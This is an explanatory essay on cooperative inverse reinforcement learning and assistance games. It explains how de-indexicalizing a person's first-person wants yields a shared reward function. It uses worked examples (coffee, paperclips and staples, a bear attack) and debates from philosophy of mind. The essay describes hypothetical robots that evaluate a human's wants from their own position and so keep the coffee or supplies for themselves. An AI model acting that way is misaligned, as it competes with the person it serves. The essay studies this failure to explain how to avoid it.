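# How assistance games turn a person's first-person wants into a shared reward function

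## Reward functions, and wants about oneself

An assistance game is a mathematical model of a machine that works on a person's behalf. It has two players, a human and a robot. Both aim at whatever the human values, but at the start only the human knows what that is, and the robot must learn it from what the human does. AI researchers use these games to study how a machine could serve someone whose goals nobody has managed to write down. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) introduced the basic version, known as CIRL, in which the two players share a single reward, the human's. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) extends the framework to a human and an assistant who interact repeatedly, and gives algorithms that each can use to learn a near-optimal way of acting.

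People usually state what they want in the first person. The outcome that would satisfy "I want coffee" depends on who says it, but two players can share a goal only if the same outcome satisfies it for both. Understanding how a model turns first-person wants into a shared goal requires some decision theory from machine learning and some philosophy about thoughts that people express with "I".

### Rewards, and inferring them from behavior

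The standard model of an agent that makes one decision after another is the Markov decision process (MDP). Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *The Principal–Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence*, sets out its parts. A *state*, s, describes whatever about the world matters for predicting what comes next and for judging how good things are. An *action*, a, is something the agent can do, and a transition distribution gives the probability of each next state, given the present state and action. A *reward function*, R(s, a), attaches a number to each action in each state. A *policy* is a rule that assigns an action, or a probability for each action, to every state. The agent's task is to find the policy with the highest expected value of

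R(s₀, a₀) + γR(s₁, a₁) + γ²R(s₂, a₂) + …

where the discount factor γ, a number below 1, makes later rewards count for less.

Suppose Ana is in her kitchen without coffee. Brewing some takes effort and brings a reward of −1, and drinking it brings a reward of 10. With γ = 0.9, brewing and then drinking is worth −1 + 0.9 × 10 = 8. Never brewing is worth 0, and putting it off by one step is worth 0.9 × 8 = 7.2, so the optimal policy is to brew at once.

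Planning of this kind derives behavior from a reward function, while inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) looks for the reward function that observed behavior maximizes. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, posed the problem for MDPs and began by characterizing all the reward functions under which a given policy is optimal, of which there are usually many. Suppose an observer sees Ana brew and drink, and already knows that brewing has a reward of −1 for her. The observer can conclude that drinking has a reward above about 1.11, since a smaller reward would not make up for the effort after discounting, but Ana's behavior fits a reward of 2 as well as it fits 200. An observer who doesn't know the reward for brewing can't even rule out a reward of zero for everything, because every policy is optimal under that function. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse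 Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls the problem ill-posed for this reason.

One common response is to assign probabilities to the possible reward functions. The *reward parameter* θ determines which reward function the person has, and the observer gives each possible value of θ a prior probability. The observer also assumes that the person tends to choose better actions, so that the probability of action a in state s is proportional to exp(βQ(s, a; θ)). Here Q is the total reward to expect from taking a and acting optimally afterwards, and β measures how reliably the person picks the best option. At β = 0 the choices are random, and as β grows they approach perfection. Each action the observer sees raises the probability of the values of θ that made it likely. Hadfield-Menell notes that the observer needs some assumption about how goals and behavior are related. Without one, no amount of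 data reveals a goal, although enough data will reveal how an environment behaves.

### The coffee problem

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues begin their case for CIRL with two flaws in using IRL to build a helpful robot, which would watch people, infer their reward function, and maximize it. First, if the robot learns that people want coffee and adopts the learned function as its own, it will want coffee itself. It need not feel anything to "want" coffee in this sense, only choose actions that lead to its having some. The 2016 paper treats this flaw as obvious and easy to fix by giving the robot the fixed objective of optimizing reward for the human. It gives far more space to the second flaw, which is that IRL assumes the person is performing the task efficiently. That assumption fails when someone stops to teach the robot, for example by showing it where the spare coffee is or what to do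 about a pot left on the heating plate.

In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Hadfield-Menell retold the story in more detail. A person gets up, washes their face and goes for coffee. A robot that infers a reward function from this routine and naively optimizes it will wash its own face and then try to drink coffee. People would instead want a robot that makes the coffee the next day while the person is still washing. Hadfield-Menell called the correction "kind of a minor tweak" and said that nobody would lose sleep over the issue.

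A robot can infer a person's reward function perfectly and still pursue the wrong goal. Hadfield-Menell traced this mistake to how researchers typically formalize IRL, as learning the reward function from the person's perspective. In an MDP with a single agent, a state such as "cup in hand" doesn't need to specify whose hand, because the model contains only one. If a robot replaces that agent, the same phrase refers to the robot's gripper. If the modeler had written "cup in Ana's hand", the same function would have led the robot to fetch a cup for Ana. The mistake therefore depends on reading states relative to whichever agent is maximizing the reward, and philosophers have a well-developed vocabulary for that way of reading.

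### Wants de dicto, de re and de se

Suppose one cup of coffee remains in the pot. Ana may want somebody to drink it before it goes cold, no matter who. That want is *de dicto* (roughly, "about what is said"), because its object is the state of affairs in which someone drinks the coffee. If she wants Ben to have it, her want is *de re* ("about the thing"), because it concerns a particular individual. If she wants to have it herself, her want is *de se* ("about oneself"). In *What is the Problem of De Se Attitudes?*, Ninan offers a rough test for *de se* wants: a person would normally express them with "I", "me" or "my", as in "I want to eat some ice-cream".

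A person can want something about himself without having a first-person want, if he doesn't realize that he is the person the want is about. The best-known example comes from the philosopher John Perry and opens the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Locating Beliefs* (2022). Perry once noticed spilled sugar in a supermarket and pushed his cart along the trail, meaning to warn the customer with the leaking bag. The trail kept getting thicker, and the customer turned out to be Perry himself. He had wanted to tell a man who was in fact himself about the sugar, but that want sent him up and down the aisles. He saw to his own cart only when he came to think "*I* am making a mess." Replacing "I" with a description or with his name does not help, because a Perry who had forgotten who he was might set off in pursuit of John Perry. Some philosophers deny that such cases raise any special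 problem for theories of belief and desire, though several of them accept the examples as a way to pick out first-person beliefs and desires.

### Lewis's proposal: what one wants is a property

On a traditional view, the object of a want is a proposition, which is true or false of the world as a whole. A proposition can be thought of as the set of possible worlds, or complete ways things could be, in which it is true. Lewis (1979), in *Attitudes De Dicto and De Se*, argued that the object of a want is better understood as a property the person wants to have. In one of his examples, someone who wants to visit Swindon wants to have the property of visiting Swindon.

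The change loses nothing, because every proposition has a corresponding property. Wanting it to be true that a certain glue dissolves in acetone becomes wanting to live in a world where it does. But some properties have no corresponding proposition. For example, no set of worlds corresponds to the property of visiting Swindon, because some inhabitants of the actual world visit it and others never do.

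Lewis uses a story about two gods to argue that wanting to have a property can't always be replaced by wanting a proposition to be true. One god lives on the tallest mountain and throws down manna, and the other lives on the coldest mountain and throws down thunderbolts. Both know exactly which world they live in, and they like it exactly as it is, so each wants every true proposition to be true and every false one to be false. Neither much cares which of the two gods he is. If one of them did want to be the god on the tallest mountain, he would have an additional want, but it couldn't be a want about another proposition, because his existing wants already cover every proposition.

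A believer in bare identities might object that a second world may exist, exactly like the first except that the gods have traded places, and that the god prefers one of these worlds to the other. Lewis considers this objection in the parallel case of knowledge. He says that even if the second world exists and the god knows he is not in it, the god's own world still has two mountains, and for all he knows he could be living on either.

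Lewis used properties as the objects of attitudes, but Perry had proposed giving each attitude two objects. When Ana wants coffee, the first object is the pair of Ana and the property of having coffee. The second is a rule that pairs whoever has the want with that property. Ben shares the first object with Ana if he wants her to have coffee, and the second if he wants coffee for himself. Lewis was sure that this scheme works as well as his own, but doubted that the extra complexity is useful. It may be useful to someone designing a robot, since it separates two senses in which a machine could "want what Ana wants".

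### Centered worlds and centered utility

Lewis's view has an equivalent form that is closer to decision theory. It goes back to W. V. Quine, who imagined a cat that wants to get onto a roof, with a dog close behind. In one possible world with many similar cats, a cat just like this one is safe on a roof and another is in a dog's jaws. We can't say whether the cat wants that world until we mark a position in it. The cat wants the world centered on the animal on the roof and fears the same world centered on the one in the dog's jaws. A *centered world* is a possible world together with a marked individual and time. Liao (2012), in *What Are Centered Worlds?*, borrows an image from Lewis in which a possible world is a map and centering it adds the arrow marked "you are here".

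The definition includes a time because a want can depend on what time it is. Lewis looked forward to sitting by the fire with the year's graduate admissions behind him, and no fact about which tasks fall on which dates amounts to their being *over*. Defining the marked center is harder than it looks. Liao argues that a point in space and time cannot distinguish two individuals who occupy the same place, and that a person paired with a time gives the wrong results for time travelers. Neither problem arises for a person and a robot in a kitchen.

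Lewis asked what would happen to decision theory if all attitudes were de se, and answered "very little". Probabilities and utilities attach to centered worlds instead of worlds, and the agent still weighs utilities by probabilities. The *centered utility function* u(w, i) measures how good world w is from the position of individual i. This notation, which is convenient but not Lewis's own, omits the time where nothing depends on it. The value of u can differ between individuals in the same world.

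Lewis's own argument for allowing such changes is a decision problem. An amnesiac lost in a library has worked out that he is either in Stanford's, where the way out is down, or in Harvard's Widener Library, where the way out is up. He also knows that each building has one lost amnesiac in it. The world in which both men go down is good for him if he is the man at Stanford and bad for him if he is the man at Widener, so a utility function that assigns a single number to each world cannot guide his choice.

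The last cup of coffee works the same way. Let a want have the value 1 where it comes true and 0 where it does not:

| World | "I have the coffee", for Ana | "I have the coffee", for Ben | "Ana has the coffee", for Ana | "Ana has the coffee", for Ben |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana gets the cup | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Ben gets the cup | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

If the robot takes Ben's place, the first two columns describe the coffee problem. The robot has learned u without error, but it evaluates u with itself as i, so it gives the highest score to the world in which it has the cup.

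People can have preferences about outcomes in which they do not exist. Someone might sincerely prefer never having lived to having caused a stranger's death. But a world without that person contains no position from which to evaluate it, so centered utility u(w, i) has no value there unless one adds a further rule. Nolan's *Selfless Desires* (2005) identified this gap as a fault in Lewis's theory. Turner's *Fitting Attitudes De Dicto and De Se*, which Liao lists as a reply to Nolan, attributes the problem to the theory's account of when an attitude fits a world. The gap does not affect wants like Ana's, which concern only outcomes in which she exists.

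### First-person does not mean selfish

A want about oneself need not be selfish. Someone who wants to be the one who feeds the hungry has a generous want, and it is first-person because u(w, i) is high where i does the feeding and low where somebody else does. An impersonal want can also have a selfish motive. For example, Ana may want the tax on coffee to fall only because she drinks six cups a day.

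Lewis drew a comparison that makes the same point from his side. A saintly crusader would like to live in a world without avoidable misery, and a snob would like to live in a better part of town. Each wants to be somewhere nice, the crusader among the possible worlds and the snob among the neighborhoods. If every want has this form, then the form cannot be what makes the snob's want petty. (Lewis trusted that the comparison did more for the snob's reputation than against the crusader's.)

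Whether a want is first-person affects whether people can agree. Two volunteers at a soup kitchen who want the hungry fed will both be content whoever serves, but if each wants to be the one who feeds the hungry and there is only one ladle, their wants conflict, even if neither volunteer is selfish.

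## How the shared reward function replaces "I" with a named human

If a robot wanted coffee for itself and only one cup was left, no outcome would satisfy both it and Ana, just as with the two volunteers and one ladle. CIRL rules out this conflict by giving both players the same reward function. Where Ana would say "I", that function has a fixed label, H.

### The parts of the game

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues define a CIRL game as a two-player Markov game with identical payoffs. A Markov game is an MDP with several players, so the next state depends on the current state and each player's action. The players are a human, or principal, H, and a robot, R. When brackets follow it, R stands for the reward function instead. The table lists the parts of the game, using the example of a kitchen where Ana plays H.

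| Part | Meaning | In the kitchen |
|---|---|---|
| S | The possible states of the world | Where the cup, the pot, Ana and the robot are |
| A_H | The human's possible actions | Brew, drink, point at the tin, wait |
| A_R | The robot's possible actions | Brew, carry the cup, wait |
| T | The probability of each next state, given the present state and both actions | A cup that the robot carries usually arrives and sometimes spills |
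| Θ | The possible values of the reward parameter θ | Ana likes coffee, or she likes tea |
| R(s, a_H, a_R; θ) | The reward for a state and a pair of actions, given θ | 10 when Ana drinks what she likes |
| P₀(s, θ) | The prior probability of each starting state and value of θ | An empty pot, and a probability of 0.7 that she likes coffee |
| γ | The discount factor | 0.9 |

The game starts with a state and a value of θ drawn from P₀. Only the human sees θ, which stays the same throughout the game. At each step, both players see the state and choose an action. Both then receive the reward R(s, a_H, a_R; θ), each sees the other's action, and the world moves to its next state.

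The robot receives rewards without seeing them. Its policy can depend on past states and actions but not on past rewards, which would often reveal θ. In the game in *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, by contrast, θ can change from round to round, and the assistant sees each reward, though it can't work out what a different action would have earned.

A policy pair, π_H for the human and π_R for the robot, has a single score, the expected discounted sum of rewards, as in an MDP. Both players receive this sum as their payoff, so no policy pair can be better for one and worse for the other. In a later version of the definition, Hadfield-Menell calls θ the human's "type" and the value of the reward function H's utility. The game contains no separate measure of how well things go for the robot.

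Both players know the prior P₀. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) points out that this allows either player to compute what the robot believes after each of the human's actions. A human who didn't know what the robot believed could hardly tell what it still needed to learn. One reviewer of the paper by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found the shared prior strange, asked whether the human doesn't simply choose θ, and suggested treating P₀ as the robot's own initial belief. A designer would probably use it that way, though the human's knowledge of it also matters. Hadfield-Menell suggested in the AXRP interview that the makers of a product with many users could fit the prior to data, while someone testing a system against the worst case should include as many reward functions as possible.

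A more doubtful assumption is that the human knows θ from the outset and that θ never changes. In the same interview, Hadfield-Menell thought a fixed θ reasonable if it stands for what a person would really want overall. But then the connection between θ and behavior might be "incredibly complicated", and assuming that the human knows θ at the start may no longer be reasonable. If θ stands for how somebody feels from day to day, the usual assumptions about behavior are more plausible, but θ will change. In *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019), a person has to discover her own preferences by trying things, and the robot sees what she tries but not how much she enjoys it. The robot still tries to increase her reward.

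### Why the human teaches and the robot learns

The reward function doesn't directly reward teaching or learning, but both occur because they can increase the reward that the players share. Suppose the robot is about to bring Ana one drink, and the reward is 10 if she likes it and 0 if she doesn't. The robot assigns a probability of 0.7 to her liking coffee, so without further evidence it brings coffee, for an expected reward of 7. If it could learn θ first, the expected reward would be 10, so learning θ is worthwhile if the effort or delay reduces the reward by less than 3. Now suppose Ana in fact likes tea. Without further evidence the robot will bring her coffee, so she gains from any demonstration that gets it to bring tea and reduces the reward by less than 10.

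These incentives depend on the identical payoffs. If the robot's payoff didn't depend on Ana's drink, it would gain nothing by learning what she likes, and if Ana got nothing out of the robot's actions, she would have no reason to put effort into teaching it.

The value of teaching depends greatly on the task and on how the robot interprets what it sees. In *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment*, Fisac, Gates and colleagues (2017) simulated a kitchen in which a person intends to cook one of four recipes and the team earns a reward only if it completes that recipe. In one version, the robot used standard IRL and the person acted without regard to what it would infer. In the other, the person took the robot's inferences into account and the robot expected her to. With a fairly reliable simulated person (β = 5), the team made the right meal 46% of the time in the first version and 97% in the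 second. With a very erratic one (β = 1), the figures were 24% and 29%, because the robot can learn little from someone whose choices are mostly noise.

A simpler game with two recipes shows where the advantage comes from. The person wants soup, but the robot initially believes she wants salad. At one point she waits instead of adding spinach. A person who wanted salad and knew the robot was watching would have added the spinach, so a robot that expects to be taught can infer she wants soup. The IRL robot sees the same actions but gets the recipe wrong.

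A robot that reads actions too literally can leave the human no way to correct it. In an example from Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, a person and a robot take turns placing blocks, and the person has one of two shapes in mind. At one stage, the first shape requires a block at the side, while for the second a block at the side and a block on top are equally good. A robot that assumes the person is working alone expects a side block with probability 1 if she wants the first shape and ½ if she wants the second. If it gave the first shape probability b beforehand, a side block raises this to 2b/(1 + b). For b = ¼ that is 0.4, so even if she wants the first shape, the robot still builds the second. A block on top would have made it certain that she wanted the second. The same happens for any b below ⅓. A robot that expects to be taught does better, because someone who wanted the second shape would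 have put her block on top to make this clear, so the robot can infer from a side block that she wants the first.

### From a centered want to a shared reward

Making soup and arranging blocks into a shape are impersonal goals. Whether the soup is ready does not depend on who is asking, so two players can share the goal as it stands. In "I have coffee", "I" refers to a different person for each player, so it must be replaced with a named human before they can share the goal.

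Let u_θ(w, i) be the centered utility function of a person whose reward parameter is θ. To turn it into a reward function that two players can share, fix i = H:

1. With H fixed, u_θ(w, H) is a single number for each world w, so it is a function of the world alone.
2. If worlds with the same s, a_H and a_R always have the same value of u_θ(w, H), then setting R(s, a_H, a_R; θ) equal to that value defines a reward function.

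The individual doing the evaluating appears in neither line, so the human and the robot get the same number. This is de-indexicalization: "I have coffee" has become "H has coffee". Scored 1 or 0 as before, the want for coffee has these values from the two possible centers:

| State | Score with i = H | Score with i = R |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody has the coffee | 0 | 0 |
| H has the coffee | 1 | 0 |
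| R has the coffee | 0 | 1 |

A robot that maximizes the middle column brings Ana the cup. If it maximizes the right-hand column instead, it keeps the cup, which is the coffee problem again.

This account of CIRL is a reconstruction. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues don't discuss centered worlds or indexicals, which are words like "I" and "now" whose reference depends on who uses them and when. But the account fits their definition closely, because their reward function has arguments for the human's action and the robot's, and none for the individual from whose position someone evaluates the result.

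The proof requires H to be the same individual in every world under consideration, and to exist there, because u has no value for a missing center. It also requires the states to be detailed enough. If a state records only "cup in hand", it covers both a world where Ana holds the cup and one where the robot does. These worlds have the values 1 and 0, so no single reward can stand for both. Adding whatever the want depends on to the state, in this case whose hand holds the cup, always fixes this, but the designer has to think of it. Hadfield-Menell told AXRP that many failures of AI systems come from missing features, meaning aspects of the world that matter to people but that the system doesn't represent.

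Ana may want coffee *now*. The game assigns a separate reward to each step, so "now" becomes the number of the step, just as "I" becomes H. She may instead care about the whole course of events, such as getting coffee on most mornings, in which case the state must keep a record of the mornings so far. If the game ends at a known step n, the designer can set every earlier reward to zero and the last one to u/γⁿ, which discounting reduces to u.

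The translation keeps the values of u for i = H and discards those for everybody else, so Ana's wanting "I have the coffee" and her wanting "Ana has the coffee" produce the same reward function. This is mostly an advantage for an assistant, because it can serve her without knowing which of the two she has in mind. It also means that a robot that is unsure about θ is unsure what H wants but not who H is, since the definition fixes that.

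Some assistance games don't need the translation. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) describes one set in Minecraft, a computer game in which players build things from blocks. A person and an assistant build a house whose design only the person has seen. The state includes each player's position and inventory, so it could represent a want like "I have ten bricks", but θ is just a pattern of blocks. Each correct placement or removal earns a reward of 1 and each incorrect one earns −1, whoever does it. There are more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible patterns. A simulated person working alone completed about 71% of the house using 200 building actions. With the trained assistant's help, the person used 158 building actions and the two completed 80% of the house. This is good evidence that a machine can learn to play large games with a shared reward, but it isn't evidence about first-person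 wants, because the house has the same value from either player's point of view.

### Two ways to adopt a reward

The CIRL paper seems to contradict itself. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues write in the introduction that "we don't want the robot to adopt the human reward function as its own", and they repeat the point in the conclusion. Yet they define the robot's payoff as exactly the human's reward. If a player's payoff function is what it tries to maximize, the robot has surely adopted the human's reward function.

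A robot could "adopt" Ana's want in two senses. It could evaluate the want from its own position, so that it maximizes u(w, R) and ends up with the coffee. Or it could value the same outcomes she does, so that it maximizes u(w, H) and brings her the coffee. The warning is about the first sense, and the definition requires the second. Of Perry's two objects, a robot that keeps the coffee shares the rule with Ana, and one that brings it to her shares the pair.

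Hadfield-Menell's explanation to AXRP supports this interpretation. He said the players share a goal because the AI system is there to act for the person and increase that person's utility. Russell, in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, contrasts the robot with an employee, whom an employer has to motivate, and notes that "the robot has no interests of its own". An employee cares about her own pay and her own evenings, so her values center on a different person than her employer's do. The robot can still have a payoff, because a payoff in game theory is only whatever a player's choices maximize, and the robot's payoff is about H. The robot's column in the table for the coffee example is therefore not part of the CIRL game.

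Hadfield-Menell and colleagues write that a principal and an agent in economics come into conflict because people have desires of their own, whereas misalignment in AI comes entirely from the robot's lack of information. They reason that anyone who could characterize the correct reward function could program it in. The claim about misalignment holds once the designer has replaced "I" with H. A robot that evaluated Ana's wants from its own position could know θ exactly and still compete with her for the last cup, and more information about her would not help.

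"Adopting" a reward can cause another problem, which would affect impersonal goals too. In their conclusion, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues contrast maximizing the human's reward with "estimating the human's reward function and adopting it as its own". A robot that did the latter might settle on an estimate and stop learning. Even if its goal correctly referred to the human, as in "H has coffee", it would keep bringing Ana coffee after she had begun to pour it down the sink. A CIRL robot's payoff depends on the actual θ, not its current estimate, so new evidence continues to matter. Russell makes the general point that a machine can replace uncertainty about its objective with an average only if no further evidence about the objective can arrive.

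### Paperclips and staples

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrate the incentive to teach with a small game about office supplies. This example also shows how the label *H* works, because the game's state records how many paperclips and staples *H* owns.

The game has two moves. The human goes first and makes two items: two staples, one of each, or two paperclips. The robot then makes 90 staples, 50 of each, or 90 paperclips. The parameter θ lies between 0 and 1 and measures how much H prefers paperclips, so that making p paperclips and q staples earns

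θp + (1 − θ)q.

At the start, every value of θ is equally likely. The robot learns nothing more after the human's move, and the reward is linear in θ, so the robot does best by acting as if θ equaled its mean.

Suppose the human's policy is to make two staples if θ is below ⅓, two paperclips if it is above ⅔, and one of each in between. If the robot sees two staples, it concludes that θ lies between 0 and ⅓, with a mean of ⅙. Its options are then worth:

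- 90 staples: ⅚ × 90 = 75
- 50 of each: 50
- 90 paperclips: ⅙ × 90 = 15

It makes the staples.

That policy was only an illustration, and the human may be able to do better. IRL would have her simply maximize the reward from her own move. She would then make two staples whenever θ is below ½, two paperclips whenever it is above ½, and one of each only at exactly ½. A robot that expects this responds to two staples with 90 more, to two paperclips with 90 more, and to one of each with 50 of each. But a human who can foresee these responses is really choosing between three totals, as Hadfield-Menell sets out in the proof: 92 staples, 51 of each, or 92 paperclips. She is indifferent between the first two when

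92(1 − θ) = 51, so θ = 41/92 ≈ 0.446.

By the same reasoning, she is indifferent between 51 of each and 92 paperclips when 92θ = 51, so θ = 51/92 ≈ 0.554. Between these values she should make one of each.

When θ = 0.49, two staples are worth 1.02 to her and one of each is worth 1, so she gives up 0.02 by demonstrating one of each. In response, the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50, instead of 90 staples, worth 45.9. The robot has no reason to change its responses now that she is teaching, so neither player can gain by deviating.

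However, the benefit is modest, raising the total reward from 69 to about 69.3 when averaged over all values of θ. One reviewer also asked whether the result depends on the players having different abilities. In this example it does. If the robot could make only the same two items as the human, she would choose between four staples, two of each and four paperclips, and the threshold would go back to ½. Other games don't need this difference. In the block game, both players can place a block at the side or on top, and the human still has a reason to teach.

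Throughout the example, everything that the robot makes is for H. Now change that, and let each player evaluate the want for office supplies from its own position, so that player i's payoff is

θ × (paperclips that i owns) + (1 − θ) × (staples that i owns).

Suppose that θ really is ⅙, that the human has made two staples and kept them, and that the robot has made 90. The payoffs depend on who ends up with the robot's staples:

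| Who gets the 90 staples | Human's payoff | Robot's payoff if it counts what H owns | Robot's payoff if it counts what it owns |
|---|---|---|---|
| H | 76.7 | 76.7 | 0 |
| R | 1.7 | 1.7 | 75 |

If the robot counts the office supplies H owns, the players agree about which outcome is better and by how much. If it counts its own supplies instead, they want opposite things and the game is no longer a CIRL game, even though θ and the formula for valuing the supplies are the same.

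The human also loses her incentive to teach. If the robot keeps whatever it makes, a human with θ = 0.49 still loses 0.02 by making one of each, and now gets nothing in return, so she makes two staples. The robot still has an incentive to learn, because θ now determines how much its own paperclips and staples are worth to it. It therefore has reason to watch her, work out which item she prefers, and make 90 of that item for itself.

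## Why two players with the same reward must still know which one they are

In a CIRL game the human and the robot always receive the same reward, so neither has to know which player it is to tell a good outcome from a bad one. But each does have to know this to act. Suppose the best plan is for the robot to make coffee and for Ana to drink it. A player who knows this plan and wants it to succeed, but doesn't know whether it is Ana or the robot, can't tell whether to make the coffee or drink it.

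### Two hikers and a bear

Ana and Ben are walking in the woods when a bear starts chasing Ana. Both believe that the bear will maul Ana unless she curls up and plays dead, both know that it isn't chasing Ben, and both want Ana to escape. Ana curls up, and Ben calls for help.

Perry introduced the example in 1977, in a few lines, to illustrate his own theory. Ninan turned it into an argument against a common picture of the mind. On that picture, a belief or a want relates a person to a *content*, the thing believed or wanted, and a content is true or false no matter who is considering it. Ninan adds two premises about what contents are for:

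- **Agreement.** Two people agree about how things are when their beliefs have the same content, and about how they would like things to be when their wants have the same content. If Ana and Ben both want Elizabeth Warren to run for president, they want the same thing.
- **Explanation.** If certain beliefs and wants explain why one person did something, then anyone else with those beliefs and wants will do it too, other things being equal. Other things are not equal if, for example, the second person is weak-willed or unable to perform the action.

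Ninan compares Explanation to what physicists expect of particles. If a particle's spin and charge explain how it moves, another particle of the same type with the same spin and charge should move the same way. If it doesn't, the explanation is incomplete.

The two premises can't both be true. Ana and Ben agree on all the relevant facts and on how they want the situation to turn out, so by Agreement they have the same relevant beliefs and wants. Those beliefs and wants explain why Ana curled up. By Explanation, Ben should curl up too, since he is able to, but nobody would expect him to.

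Ninan argues that we can explain what Ana and Ben do without supposing that they disagree about the situation. Ana believes she is the one the bear is chasing, Ben believes he is the one whose companion it is chasing, and both are right.

The hikers example avoids a weakness in Perry's better-known story of the messy shopper, because the hikers know exactly who everyone is. Skeptics have pointed out that the shopper story works equally well without any first-person belief. A customer could follow the trail of sugar in search of Clark Kent and walk past Superman again and again, not realizing that the two names belong to one man. That confusion is an old puzzle that has nothing to do with "I".

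Ninan (2019), in *De Se Attitudes and Action*, explains how first-person beliefs differ from other beliefs. If Carl believes that Mark Twain is buried in Elmira, Diane can have a belief that is true in exactly the same circumstances and affects her behavior in the same way. If she wants to visit the grave, she too will go to Elmira. But if Ana believes "If I curl up, the bear will leave", Ben can't match her belief in both respects. He can believe "If you curl up, the bear will leave", or the same thing about "Ana" or "the woman in the red hat". These beliefs are true in the same circumstances as Ana's, but none of them will make him curl up. He would need to believe "If I curl up, the bear will leave", and that belief would be about Ben instead of Ana. Ninan presents this contrast as a plausible hypothesis, not an established conclusion.

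Lewis responded by appealing to properties, which, unlike propositions, can hold of Ana and not of Ben. Gottlob Frege held that each person has first-person thoughts that nobody else can think. Perry used two objects, one to explain agreement and the other to explain action. CIRL's separation of the reward function from the policies most resembles Perry's approach.

### The bear attack as a CIRL game

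Replace Ben with a robot, so that Ana is H and her companion is R. Each can either curl up or call for help, and they act at the same moment. Both know that the bear is chasing H. The shared reward depends on what they do:

| | R curls up | R calls for help |
|---|---|---|
| **H curls up** | 6 | 10 |
| **H calls for help** | 0 | 0 |

Curling up saves Ana, and a call from the robot brings a ranger, which adds another 4 to the shared reward. If Ana stands and shouts, the bear mauls her.

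In most CIRL games, an obvious reason for the two players to behave differently is that only the human knows θ. To rule out this explanation, suppose that the robot has already learned θ exactly, so neither player knows anything about the situation that the other doesn't. Both can work out that the best policy pair has H curl up and R call for help, for a reward of 10. They still have to do different things, even though they want the same outcome and agree about how to reach it.

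Writing the policy pair as a single rule shows where the difference lies. Let h be the history that both players have observed, and let i be the player who is choosing. With θ known, define

π(h, H) = π_H(h) and π(h, R) = π_R(h).

At the start of the bear game, π(h, H) is "curl up" and π(h, R) is "call for help". The history is the same in both cases, so no rule that depends on h alone can produce both actions. De-indexicalization removed i from the centered utility function u(w, i) by fixing it as H, but the policy still needs i as an input.

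In this game, the information is worth 4. Suppose that neither player knows its role and both have to follow the same rule. If both curl up, the reward is 6, and if both call for help, it is 0. Random choices don't improve on this. If each player independently curls up with probability p, the expected reward is

6p² + 10p(1 − p) = 10p − 4p²,

which rises steadily to 6 at p = 1. Knowing their roles would bring the players 10.

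Perry used one object to explain agreement and another to explain action. The reward function corresponds to the first, and the rule together with the value of i corresponds to the second. Perry observed that two people who both think "A bear is about to attack me" will both roll up in a ball. Likewise, two players who both think they are H will both curl up, whatever their reward function is.

The problem arises even when the reward isn't about H. Suppose a person and a robot are building a house together, and the best next step is for one to fit the door while the other fits the window. The reward is for a finished house, whoever builds it, so it never contained an "I" to remove. Each builder must still know which job is its own. The players' roles are irrelevant only when the best plan has both do the same thing, such as keeping quiet while a baby sleeps.

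### The skeptics' reply

Many philosophers think this literature makes too much of the first person. Stokke distinguishes two claims. *Essentialism* holds that intentional action requires first-person thoughts. *Exceptionalism* holds that first-person thoughts require a change to standard theories of belief and desire. Ninan uses the bear attack to argue for exceptionalism. Magidor calls exceptionalism a myth and argues in particular against Lewis's move from possible worlds to centered ones. Morgan (2023) illustrates the skeptical view with a comparison to mammals native to Wyoming or France, which have important things in common, but only those that all mammals share.

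Cappelen and Dever (2017), in *Action Without the First Person Perspective*, reject essentialism too. Their main example is François, who ducks under a table because somebody is about to shoot him. The usual explanation would mention beliefs such as "I am in danger". They replace "I" with his name. François believes that François is in danger, wants François to be safe, and believes that François will be safe if François ducks. They consider this a complete explanation of why he ducks.

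An explanation of why François ducks that cites only attitudes about François seems to apply equally to anyone else in the room. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scepticism About Essential Indexicality & Agency* adds a bystander, Anais, who has the same three attitudes but runs for help instead. In an earlier book, Cappelen and Dever reply that each agent has an inventory of actions it can perform, and that an intention leads to action only when it matches something in that inventory. "François ducks" is in François's inventory but not in Anais's. Magidor makes essentially the same point by saying that Jack runs by lifting Jack's legs and Jill runs by lifting Jill's.

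CIRL illustrates this reply well, because its definition gives the human and the robot separate action sets. In the game about office supplies, the human can make only a small batch and the robot only a large one. If both receive the plan "H makes one of each, then R makes 50 of each", the robot's machinery can carry out only the second half, so the robot doesn't have to work out which player it is.

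Ninan replies that people also perform actions that are not specific to anyone, such as curling up, which Ben can do just as Ana can. So the actions available to Ben don't explain why he stays on his feet, and the clause "other things being equal" can't be used to defend Explanation.

Testing the rejoinder on CIRL requires a game in which the human and the robot have the same actions, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used one in their experiments. Two players share control of a robot on a grid. The human steers for the first half of the game while the robot player watches, and the robot player steers for the second half. Each player can move north, south, east or west on their own turn and does nothing on the other's. Since only one player can move at any given step, a skeptic could fairly object that their available actions still differ. That objection doesn't apply to the bear game, where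 both players act at once and both can take either action, so neither can work out what to do from a list of available actions.

Cappelen and Dever answer that "curling up" is a *type* of action, and that they never said people with the same beliefs and wants would perform the same types. That would be plainly false for some types, such as doing something dangerous, because two people can have the same beliefs and wants while only one is in a dangerous place. In the bear game, they could add that the reward depends on a pair of actions, and that H controls only the first and R only the second. Both players can curl up, but only H can make "H curls up" true.

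That account of how the game works is accurate, but it conflicts with how people predict behavior. They expect to predict an action like curling up from beliefs and wants alone, though not whether the action is dangerous, which depends on the surroundings. If the same beliefs and wants lead Ana to curl up and Ben to shout, predicting what either will do requires a further fact. The skeptics accept this and say that the further fact concerns bodies and abilities, not another belief.

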